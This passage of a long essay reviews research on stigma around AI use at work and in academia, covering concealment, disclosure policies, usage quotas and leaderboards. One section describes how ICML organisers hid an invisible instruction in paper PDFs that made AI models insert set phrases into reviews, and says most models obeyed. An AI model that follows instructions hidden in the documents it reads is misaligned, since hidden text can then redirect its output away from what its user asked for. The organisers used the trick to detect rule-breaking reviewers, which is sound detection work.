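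Reif and colleagues' findings fit this complaint, since their raters judged a worker helped by AI more harshly than one helped by a coworker. *AI Could Have Written This* (Sarkar, 2025) goes further and treats the phrase in its title as a classist slur that knowledge workers use to guard the boundaries of their class. The evidence that weaker groups are penalized more is mixed. In the engineers' experiment, the penalty for women was about twice that for men, but neither gender nor occupation affected the ratings by office workers.

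Lessig's comparison works well for a speech or a routine letter, but less well when others must rely on the author having understood the text. A speechwriter has at least thought about every sentence, whereas a person can send a chatbot's output without reading it. Lessig returned to the subject in December with *Against AI-Shaming v2*, on the rise of AI-written judicial opinions. The analogy is close there because judges have long had clerks who draft for them, but a litigant who loses a case has a strong claim to know that a person followed the reasoning.

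Some of the disapproval may well be deserved. AI reduces the ability and effort a person needs to get a result, as Reif and colleagues note in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, an earlier poster on their research. A good result is then weaker evidence of either. An engineer who becomes a little less sure of a coder's skill after hearing that AI helped write some code may be reasoning correctly. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told LeadDev that Acar and colleagues seem to assume that adoption is good and to ignore legitimate reservations engineers may have.

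Careless use also takes up other people's time. Scientific American reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found engineers helping coworkers who had produced incomplete software with AI, and that some open-source projects have seen more low-quality AI submissions, which drain their core developers' time. AI use can also affect people who receive no bad work. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which participants who believed that AI had written a set of slogans were 3.4 percentage points less willing to contribute their own, a 13% drop from the baseline. If a team's members react similarly, one person's use of AI can lower everyone else's effort. Even *This essay is 10% AI generated*, published by the technology investor a16z, argues that mocking AI-written prose serves a social function.

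These arguments justify disapproval of unchecked work, and perhaps a modest loss of confidence in an AI user's unaided skill. They cannot explain why a woman should lose twice as many points as a man for the same code. Saravi (2026), in *AI shaming is not AI literacy*, makes a similar distinction for universities, arguing that criticism of AI is necessary but that ridiculing its users damages trust and discourages them from being open about using it. Ridicule can also become a substitute for fighting political opponents or AI companies. Requarth, in *Detect and punish*, describes left-leaning writers who see a colleague's AI use as siding with a political enemy, and doubts that punishing it is productive. Dash (2026), in *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI*, sympathises with moral objections to the large AI companies, but argues that shaming people over AI output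 will not stop those companies.

### Whether the penalty is shrinking

If only non-users impose the penalty, as the experiments on engineers suggest, it should fade as AI spreads. In the tipping model, if 94% of an office's staff used AI, as in Atlassian's survey, the penalty would fall to 6% of its original size.

Yet in spring 2026, Atlassian's hypothetical colleague still scored 24 points lower when they disclosed using AI. One reason may be that the 94% includes people who had a chatbot tidy a single email. Only about two-thirds used AI regularly, and the lenient raters in the experiments by Reif and colleagues were frequent users. Another reason may be that some users still disapprove of AI use, or at least think it bad form to mention it. A third possibility is that people become lenient when they see colleagues approve of AI, not merely use it, since there is almost no laziness penalty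 in workplaces that celebrate AI.

In the study of family doctors' advertisements, younger participants marked down doctors who used AI more severely than older participants did, so we can't assume that younger people will end the penalty. These participants were judging as patients, though, and may judge their own colleagues less harshly.

The experiments differ too much in their raters, tasks and scales to show whether judgments have changed over time. Yang and colleagues expect clinicians to change their minds as AI becomes more common in medicine. They collected their ratings in August and September 2024, so presenting the same diabetes story to clinicians at the same hospitals now would directly test that prediction.

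## Whether disapproval reduces AI use or only hides it

Workers who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI may use it less, or they may use it as much as before and hide it. In the best experiment on the question, freelancers took about a seventh less AI advice when an evaluator could see them taking it. When observers see only the finished work, the evidence points more towards concealment. In some scientific fields, most recent papers show signs of AI use, but hardly any authors disclose it.

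### What freelancers did when an evaluator could see

In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, a marketplace for remote work, to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories such as bears, bicycles and boats. Workers chose a category for each of 50 images, each time then seeing an AI recommendation, which Almog said was right 85% of the time. Workers who had chosen a different category could keep their answer or switch. The job paid $10, and a human resources (HR) specialist would score everyone to help decide which 30% could return for a second job at double the pay.

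Almog randomly assigned the workers to three conditions and told them what the specialist would know about them:

| Condition | What the specialist would know | Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Accuracy only | 30.5% | 79.1% |
| Public | Accuracy and how often the worker switched | 26.5% | 76.3% |
| Public with reassurance | The same, plus an assurance that all the workers had strong records | 25.9% | 76.5% |

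The two public groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them. Participants in the public groups changed their answers on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% in the private group. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, the visibility of their AI use caused these differences.

The workers had good reason to take the AI's advice. Almog had told them that the specialist would score them only on their likely accuracy in another session of the same task, with the same AI help. None of them was more accurate alone than the AI, and the private group averaged only 55% accuracy before seeing its recommendations.

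Almog explains the loss with a threshold. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer when less than 85% sure of their own. If the worker minds switching in view of the specialist as much as losing ten points of accuracy, they switch only when less than 75% sure. Someone who is 80% sure then keeps their own answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right.

The workers in the public groups could have compensated by trying harder or by rejecting only bad advice. They spent about two seconds longer on each first guess, but those guesses were no more accurate. To test whether they had become choosier, Almog randomly undid 14% of the switches in the private group's results, which cut that group's gain from AI help from 23.8 points to 20.4. The public groups gained 20.3 points, about what they would have gained by rejecting the extra advice at random.

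Almog had expected workers to cut back less on AI if they were told that the specialist already trusted their records, since they might have been cutting back because the specialist knew so little about them. The reassurance made no difference. In a later questionnaire, workers often said it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. This is some evidence against Reif's suggestion that the penalty might be weaker among people who know each other, though one sentence of reassurance is a poor substitute for years of working together.

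To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose one quality to emphasise in the public feedback on their Upwork profile. In the private group, 12% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 26% of workers who had heard that the feedback would also show whether they used AI more than average. Effort remained the most popular choice in both groups, but the difference suggests that these workers worried about seeming unsure of their own judgment as well as seeming lazy.

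The workers were right to fear a penalty. Almog asked returning workers from the public groups to score 20 profiles of other workers, and paid them partly according to the accuracy of the person they were paired with. Each extra percentage point of accuracy added about one point to a score out of 100, and each extra point of AI reliance took off 0.36. Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one image wrong. Of the 93 evaluators, 70 gave scores that had a statistically clear link with AI reliance, and 69 of those 70 marked it down. Some of this penalty could be reasonable, because a worker who reaches 80% accuracy while rarely switching to the AI's answer probably recognises more images unaided. But the evaluators' bonus depended on accuracy with AI available, which the profiles already showed.

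The experiment tested a narrow use of AI, in which workers accepted or rejected labels for pictures and did not draft anything with a chatbot. The observer also influenced their chance of more work, as a manager would, so the result is weaker evidence about disapproval from colleagues. Almog's companion study found that people also took less advice when observed by someone whose opinion could not affect their pay, which suggests that colleagues may have some influence too.

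The reduction was modest. When the AI disagreed with them, workers in the public groups still switched 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the private group. They could hide their AI use from the specialist only by using it less, whereas someone drafting a report at home can use a chatbot and delete the evidence.

### What one company's records can show

The company behind the code-review experiment provides evidence from ordinary work. Çıtak reports that the researchers had records for 28,698 of its software engineers (SSTI gives 28,696) from January to December 2024. The company had installed its coding assistant on every work computer, and engineers could activate it with one click. After a year, 41% had used it at least once.

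The differences between men and women fit the idea that stigma held people back. In the first month, 9% of men and 5% of women tried the assistant. By the twelfth, the figures were 43% and 31%, widening the gap from 4 points to 12. Among engineers who used it, the median woman sent 222 prompts and copied 15 lines of AI-generated code, compared with 327 prompts and 34 lines for the median man. Women also lost about twice as many points as men in the code-review experiment. Gai told HR Reporter that the female engineers had no problem with the idea of using the tool and thought it made them more productive, but still did not use it.

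In a survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected using the AI tool to do almost no damage to their manager's opinion of them had adopted it, compared with 33% of those who expected a lot of damage. This expectation statistically accounted for part of the gender and age gaps in adoption.

These figures do not show that stigma caused most of the non-use. Even among engineers who expected almost no penalty, 39% had not adopted the tool. The average expected penalty was below 2 on the survey's seven-point scale, so most engineers already expected little penalty, and removing the remaining fear would have raised total use only a little. Not using the tool could also have made engineers expect a larger penalty, because people who have not tried a tool may more easily imagine that managers disapprove of it.

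The records cover only the company's own assistant. An engineer who pasted code into an outside chatbot, perhaps because it left no trace at work, would appear in them as a non-user. If some engineers did this, the records would make hidden use look like reduced use. The records also cover a 2024 tool that mainly completed code, so they are weak evidence about the agents engineers use now.

### Hidden use among students and workers

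The most direct attempts to measure concealment have been among students. University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* describes how Ling, Kale and Imas asked undergraduates at their university about their own AI use and then about their peers'. People ashamed of a habit may deny it but will readily attribute it to others. The Hechinger Report says that 60% of the 338 students reported using AI themselves, while 90% said the average student on campus did.

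Imas, an economist, argues in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the true figure for student AI use is nearer 90%, and says ChatGPT is open on laptops all over the lecture room. When the researchers asked a second group of 98 students to explain the gap, they mostly pointed to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work.

The gap between 60% and 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. If 60% of students use AI, the average student uses it, and everyone in an honest and well-informed class would say so. The answers about frequency are stronger evidence. Students typically said that their peers used AI four or five days a week, but the most common answer about themselves was zero or one day. Students may still overestimate their peers' use, as they often do with heavy drinking, because they notice the peers who use AI more than those who don't. One respondent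 in the second survey offered this explanation.

In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto used a list experiment, which does not depend on guesses about others. Each person says only how many statements on a list apply to them, and a random half get a list that also includes the sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people to whom that statement applies, without exposing anyone. Among Vietnamese undergraduates, the estimated share who had cheated with AI was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly. Cheating can lead to punishment as well as shame, so the result probably overstates how much office workers conceal their AI use.

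Surveys differ on how many workers hide their AI use. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey in which 53% of employees did not disclose their AI use to their employers. In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, about three in four American knowledge workers said they were open about it with their manager and peers. Workers may have become more open between the two surveys, but the questions and samples also differ.

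Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, between December 2024 and January 2025. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed hiding AI use to shame or a wish to look better than one's colleagues, but some of these workers saw hiding it as a skill. They removed the telltale signs from AI output and took their success as proof that they knew their field. This left colleagues with fewer chances to learn from them. With so few participants, all regular users, the study cannot show how common this is, and it excluded anyone whom disapproval had put off AI altogether.

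What people hide also depends on the audience. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) quotes one respondent who "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", and describes situations in which people would tell colleagues, but not clients, that they had used AI. It also reports that a lecturer would not share a failed AI experiment because colleagues were so enthusiastic about AI. Similarly, Imas expects that staff in workplaces that encourage AI may claim to use it more than they do. Surveys can therefore overstate or understate AI use, depending on which answer the respondent's employer would prefer.

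### Misjudging the norm

Hidden use can lead people to misjudge their colleagues, as the landlords in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example did. This is called pluralistic ignorance, where most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because they believe the others accept it. If most associates at a law firm draft with AI but none admits it, a newcomer may conclude that serious lawyers write everything themselves.

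Experiments with firms suggest that correcting such mistakes can change behaviour. UCLA Anderson Review reports research in which 93% of respondents underestimated the share of competitors that had adopted one or both of two technologies, on average by about 25 percentage points. The researchers told a random half of them the true figures. Of those firms, 44.3% later said they planned to adopt robotics by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the others. These are plans rather than purchases, and firms may copy rivals for fear of losing business, which has little to do with stigma.

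The correction could also reduce use. The Chicago students seem, if anything, to overestimate how much their peers rely on AI, and The Hechinger Report notes that this could push them to use it to keep up. Many American colleges once tried to correct a similar overestimate of binge drinking by publicising that most students drink moderately, and some public health officials say students then reported less heavy drinking.

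Publishing the number of AI users would not help if people are right that their colleagues disapprove. Almog contrasts the Upwork result with research on women's employment in Saudi Arabia, where simple information could correct mistaken beliefs about a norm. The freelancers' beliefs were accurate, since they themselves marked others down for using AI. A workplace where people disapprove of AI use has a real norm against it, even if most of them use AI.

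### AI-assisted text in scientific papers

Academic publishing allows a much larger test, because researchers can check millions of papers for signs of AI use and compare the results with what authors disclose. It is hard to tell whether a chatbot wrote a given paragraph, but AI assistance changes how often certain words occur across thousands of papers.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers, using 379 words that their earlier work had linked to AI. They extended each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 to estimate how often it would have occurred without AI. In December 2025, the word "these" should have been in 33% of abstracts but was in 50%. Let β be the share of abstracts written with AI help, h the share of unaided abstracts that contain the word, and a the share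 of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. Then

observed share = (1 − β) × h + β × a

Nobody can observe a, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then repeated the calculation with sets of words so large that almost any AI-assisted text would contain at least one of them, which brings a close to 1 and the minimum close to the true share. They estimate that 77% of full papers showed signs of AI help in 2025, rising to 89% in December.

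Estimates for other fields and other definitions are lower. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, put the share at 54% for 2025, and at 36% or more under every assumption they tried. *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI* (2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gives 12.4% for biomedical papers in 2025, but counts only papers with at least one passage that a detector classified as AI-written. Most authors seem to use AI to polish or rephrase, and a much smaller group publishes whole passages that read as machine-written.

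All the word-based estimates depend on an assumption about how people would write today without chatbots. The estimates would be too high if writers picked up phrases from AI, and too low if writers avoided them. There is some evidence of avoidance, as use of "delve" fell after it became famous in early 2024 as a sign of AI, while other words that AI favours kept rising. Saad and Ting found that the excess of telltale words more than halved between 2023 and 2026, which they attribute to authors adapting. Newer models may also use the words less. Papers that openly declare AI use have become harder to distinguish too, even though their authors have little reason to hide it.

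Differences between countries suggest that the benefits of AI matter a good deal to authors. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of the 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers showed signs of AI help, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. The estimates were 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom. These authors publish in the same literature, but a chatbot saves more work for someone writing in a second language.

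### Journal policies and the missing disclosures

Journals have relied mainly on disclosure. In 2023, bodies including the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors said AI could not be an author and researchers must declare its use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. By January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy He and Bu could find, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies.

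Hardly any journal had prohibited AI use, so this does not show that prohibition fails. Among the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing, so continued growth in AI use did not break their rules. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and a paper can take months to appear, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers in the sample. Their method also could not distinguish permitted polishing from text written by a chatbot.

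Disclosure counts are a more direct test of the policies. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 whose authors disclosed using AI for writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, when they estimate that one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed signs of it. Two-thirds of the 76 papers were in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of the journals had one. That is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference, assuming that journals with and without them contributed similar numbers of papers. Disclosure was also rare among the astronomers, at 0.81% of 2025 papers, or one for every 66 with a trace of AI.

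The Times Higher Education headline *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) attributes the scarcity of disclosures to stigma. He and Bu suggest that authors fear for their reputation or expect harsher treatment from reviewers, but they did not test this. The few disclosures are consistent with that explanation. Saad and Ting read all the declarations they found and report that almost all named grammar, clarity or language editing, the uses least likely to embarrass an author.

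Authors may also fail to disclose AI use because nobody clearly asks them to. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025, up from 1.1% in 2024. Most were in journals from one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate AI declaration in the manuscript. If that request is why Elsevier's journals have far more disclosures, the lack of disclosure elsewhere is partly due to poor instructions.

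Many disclosure instructions are vague. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined 65 computer science conferences and found that 35 had disclosure policies, most of which borrowed from the policies of large professional societies. None of the societies specified what details an author must give. A critic Bradford interviewed for *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* blames publishers for exempting "light editing", which has no clear limit.

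Few articles in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal, disclosed AI use despite its written policy. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 articles as containing AI-generated text, and only six of those disclosed AI use. Another nine articles disclosed it without being flagged. Unclear policy wording may explain why someone who fixed their grammar with a chatbot did not disclose it, but it is a less convincing explanation when whole passages are AI-generated.

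### Rules backed by detection

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI research conference, tested whether its peer reviewers were following its rules on AI use. Policy A banned reviewers from using AI, while Policy B let them use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains that authors could require Policy A for their papers only if they were willing to follow it as reviewers. The conference assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

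Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers caught people who broke the rule:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each submitted paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any AI that read it to include both phrases in the review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

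The chance of any given pair of phrases is less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

The organisers found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. Of those reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own work considered, and the conference rejected the 497 papers they had submitted. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had triggered the test. The 1% understates how often people broke the rule, since the total includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed some AI use. The organisers acknowledge that the method was easy to evade and that information about it was public for almost all of the review period. It may have caught only people who gave the whole PDF to a chatbot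 and copied out the answer.

These reviewers had agreed to avoid AI when they could have asked for the other policy. They used it anyway when they thought nobody would know, despite their promise and any respect they had for colleagues who wanted human reviews. We cannot tell how many other reviewers kept the promise because they cared about it.

Detection raises the chance of discovery (q in the tipping model), but only for some kinds of use. In the organisers' tests, most AI models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. A reviewer who pasted in a paper and copied the output therefore ran a high risk of losing their own submission, while one who asked a chatbot about the paper and reworded its answers ran almost none. Reviewers will probably respond by rewriting what the AI gives them. That could improve reviews if rewriting makes them read the paper, or it could teach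 them to hide their AI use better.

A disclosure rule penalises those who obey it if there is no way to detect undeclared AI use. Authors who declare AI use risk the loss of standing measured in the rating experiments, while those who say nothing usually risk very little. Gai argued in HR Reporter that forcing employees to report AI use would probably lead marginalised groups to avoid AI and others to lie. Gai would rather drop the "AI-generated" label or turn it into a mark of merit. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre disagreed and said people should keep disclosing at least until AI is so common that nobody needs to ask.

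Another AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), combined the two approaches for 2026. ICLR says authors must disclose any use of AI, and it rejects papers whose authors used it extensively without saying so. This makes disclosure the safer choice for heavy users if organisers can recognise heavy use, but light users still have little reason to disclose.

The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, has focused on the harm that careless AI use causes. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obviously AI-generated content. A moderator can check whether a reference exists without knowing whether AI wrote it, and the rule does not require authors who used AI carefully to admit it. In October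 2026 arXiv also capped the number of papers that each person may submit. Hiding AI use does not help anyone get around the cap, because arXiv only has to count papers to enforce it, but the cap also limits researchers who write every word themselves.

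## When pay, jobs and managers outweigh colleagues' opinion

The paralegal in the tipping model avoided AI because the tool was worth 15 dollars a day, while colleagues' disapproval was as bad as losing 20 dollars a day. Economic pressure can reverse that choice in three ways.

AI can raise workers' earnings. A freelance translator who finishes twice as many pages earns more immediately, whereas a salaried paralegal benefits only if the firm notices the extra output and rewards it.

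Workers can also lose out by refusing to use AI. If promotions go to colleagues who use it, the loss grows as more of them do. Suppose the paralegal expects to lose 10 dollars a day by refusing if everyone else in the office uses AI, and proportionately less if only some do. The paralegal then starts using AI when 17% of the office does, instead of 25%. As AI spreads, disapproval fades and the loss from refusing grows, so each effect strengthens the other.

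Finally, an employer can reward or require AI use. A bonus worth slightly more than 5 dollars a day would persuade the paralegal to use AI even if nobody else did. Colleagues may also think less badly of someone who uses AI because they have to. But employers can reward only what they can see, and it is easier to see how often people open a tool than whether it helps.

### Developers use tools they distrust

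Software developers face all three pressures, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed them about AI every year since 2023. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the share who used AI or planned to use it rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) counts only current users, whose share grew faster. The last row of the table comes from the 2026 survey, which received 30,903 responses (Stack Overflow, 2026).

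| Year | Use AI tools | Favourable view of them | Unfavourable view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | – | – |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 6% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 20% |
| 2026 | Question changed | 62% | 22% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of developers with an unfavourable view of AI tools tripled, yet the share using them rose by 17 percentage points. Trust in the accuracy of AI output fell from 40% to 29%, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The most common complaint, from 45% of respondents, was that AI solutions were almost right, but not quite, and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code.

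Developers who distrust AI output have to check it, which reduces their gain from using it. Growing use despite growing distrust therefore suggests that other benefits or pressures outweighed their doubts. Developers may also, or instead, use AI mainly where mistakes are easy to catch. In 2026, 48% said they trusted the output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it with important work decisions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, while 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

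The surveys are weaker evidence about peer norms because someone can dislike a tool without thinking less of colleagues who use it. The answers show that private doubts did not stop adoption, but they don't show that developers defied their colleagues.

Few developers seem to have adopted AI because they expected it to take their jobs. In 2025, 64% did not see it as a threat to their job, down from 68% a year earlier. Falling behind other developers may be a more common worry. In 2026, 79% wanted to improve their AI skills, and Stack Overflow comments that everybody is being asked to "get onboard or get left behind". Higher output probably matters too. Among respondents to the 2025 question on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision, 69% said agents had made them more productive.

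Opinion seems to have steadied since 2025. In 2026, 62% of respondents viewed AI favourably. Among daily users the share was 71%, though this may be partly because enthusiasts use AI most. Stack Overflow says trust has risen enormously, with 87% of respondents now trusting AI output to some degree. However, it changed the answer options in 2026, and three of the four it counts as trust are conditional, such as "low-risk work tasks only".

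Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains why the figures on use are also hard to compare. The 2026 survey asked about AI tools "at work" and let people tick the kinds they used. It no longer asked whether they were developers by profession. Respondents have always chosen to take part, and most hear about the survey through Stack Overflow. The survey may therefore miss some heavy AI users, since 64% of respondents now visit the site less for simple questions. The share of respondents using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026, an increase that is probably too large for these problems to explain.

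### When heavy use became a mark of status

Some employers have pushed developers to use AI. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* reports that internal surveys found many Meta engineers were not using AI tools consistently. In response, the company added AI use to performance reviews, tracked adoption on dashboards, and created a game that awarded employees badges for AI milestones.

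One Meta employee went further and built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It used company data on more than 85,000 employees to rank the 250 who used the most tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Fortune (2026) reports that it awarded titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee, and some left agents running for hours to improve their ranking. The practice became known as "tokenmaxxing". The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a report by The Information that calls it Silicon Valley's newest form of "conspicuous consumption".

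Using AI raised an engineer's standing on the leaderboard but lowered it in the code-review experiment. Both can happen in the same industry because the reviewers were judging one piece of work, while the leaderboard measured only how much engineers used AI. When heavy use brings status, people have a reason to exaggerate their AI use instead of hiding it. An employee came up with the leaderboard, so management's pressure had begun to create a peer norm.

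Amazon had a similar experience. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked them by the tokens they consumed. Developers ran unnecessary tasks to raise their counts, and Amazon scrapped the scheme within the month. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect their performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reports that several employees told the Financial Times they worried managers were watching, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. If workers don't believe such assurances, a leaderboard can act as an unwritten requirement to use AI.

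### The company that required 200 queries a month

A token count cannot show how much of the use was real work. To find out, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied the text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees of a medical-device company in China sent to its AI assistant between March and December 2025. They call the company MedTech Corp.

The assistant could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could produce a customer profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by hand. But only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all non-production staff to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once got a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined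 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

By the end of April, 46% of employees had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. The order probably caused this rise, because it was so sudden. But the order applied everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many employees would have tried the assistant anyway. About 41% of the staff covered by the order had still not sent a query after three months.

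Many of those who complied were filling a quota. Among active users, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% sent no more than 220. They rushed at the end of the month, when each working day accounted for 7% to 8% of the month's total, compared with about 3% in the first half. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of queries as repeated, personal or off-task. They counted a query as a repeat only if its wording was identical to one the employee had sent earlier that month, so the figure misses reworded repeats. They used a language model to judge whether queries were related to work, and its labels agreed closely with human readers' labels in a sample of 1,000.

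In July, after branches reported that staff found the target too time-consuming, headquarters halved it to 100. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as a rule and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight switched later and 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year. This unplanned variation let Gong and colleagues compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

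| Among active users | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent exactly the target | 12% | 11% |
| Exceeded the target by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Halving the target cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26 of the 29. Other work-related queries fell by fewer than three, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Queries with the highest score for job relevance rose by 11.5 a month. The staff who had clustered around 200 cut back the most.

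Little real work probably disappeared, though the margin of error for work-related queries includes a fall of about 12 a month. The estimate also became more negative when Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own trend. The main conclusion holds either way, because quota-filling accounted for most of the decline.

Sales also rose by 7% among the roughly 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see. They worked in only eight branches, but dropping any one branch left the estimate about the same. They may have sold more because they spent less time inventing queries, used the assistant for better purposes or avoided the rush at the end of the month. Gong and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and they did not observe whether anyone acted on the assistant's answers.

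Forcing people to use AI thus seems effective at getting them to try it, but much less effective at making it part of their work. It also distorts usage records. Hidden use can make the records understate adoption, but a quota makes them overstate it, because people use AI without purpose just to be seen using it. A company that looked only at total queries would have concluded that halving the target was a setback.

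The study doesn't show whether use would continue after the order ended, because no branch dropped its target. In the tipping model, use lasts if workers gain from the tool and their colleagues have stopped disapproving. A quarter of active users made well over 100 queries, so some evidently found the assistant useful, but most stopped near the number the company had set.

### Managers who support AI without a quota

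Managers can also encourage AI use by supporting it. In *AI in the Workplace*, Kemp reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees. The survey compared workers whose organisations provide AI tools by whether they strongly agreed with four statements.

| Statement | Frequent users among those who strongly agree | Among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with the systems I use | 88% | 55% |
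| My manager actively supports AI use | 78% | 44% |
| My organisation supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| My organisation has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

Frequent users are people who use AI at least a few times a week. The 34-point gap for managers' support is as large as the gap for how well the tools fit, which suggests that a supportive manager matters about as much as suitable software. But supportive managers weren't assigned at random, so the gap may have other causes. Managers may be keener on AI in jobs where it is more useful, and people who use AI every day have more chances to notice their manager's support. None of the four statements is about colleagues' approval, so we can't tell from the survey whether a manager's support outweighs a team's disapproval.

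Among employees with access to AI tools, 67% of leaders were frequent users, compared with 52% of managers and 46% of staff without management duties. Kemp attributes the difference mainly to desk work such as writing and planning, which suits current tools. Because the people who decide promotions tend to use AI more than junior staff do, a junior employee who avoids it to please colleagues may displease those with more power.

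Managers' support does less to persuade people whose objections are moral. Of the employees who had access to AI but never used it, 43% said they were ethically opposed to it, compared with 25% of those who used it infrequently. Another 39% of non-users did not believe that AI could help with their work, although some people may have given both reasons. Better training could persuade the doubters if AI is useful in their jobs. A bonus would persuade the ethical objectors only if it were large enough to make them act against their principles, and a quota might well lead to the same empty queries as at MedTech Corp.

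### Physicians adopt AI despite the penalty

Physicians are a harder test of whether economic pressure outweighs colleagues' opinion, because they depend on their colleagues' respect and the clinicians at Johns Hopkins rated AI users much lower. Physicians have still adopted AI quickly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 American physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

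In its publicity, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the American Medical Association says that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% in 2023. But the full report describes the 81% as "awareness or use", and the figure includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Without them, the comparable increase is from 38% to 72%, which is still nearly double. The survey also listed 17 applications in 2026, up from 15 in 2024, which gave physicians more chances to say yes.

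Most of the growth has been in paperwork and reading.

| Application | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

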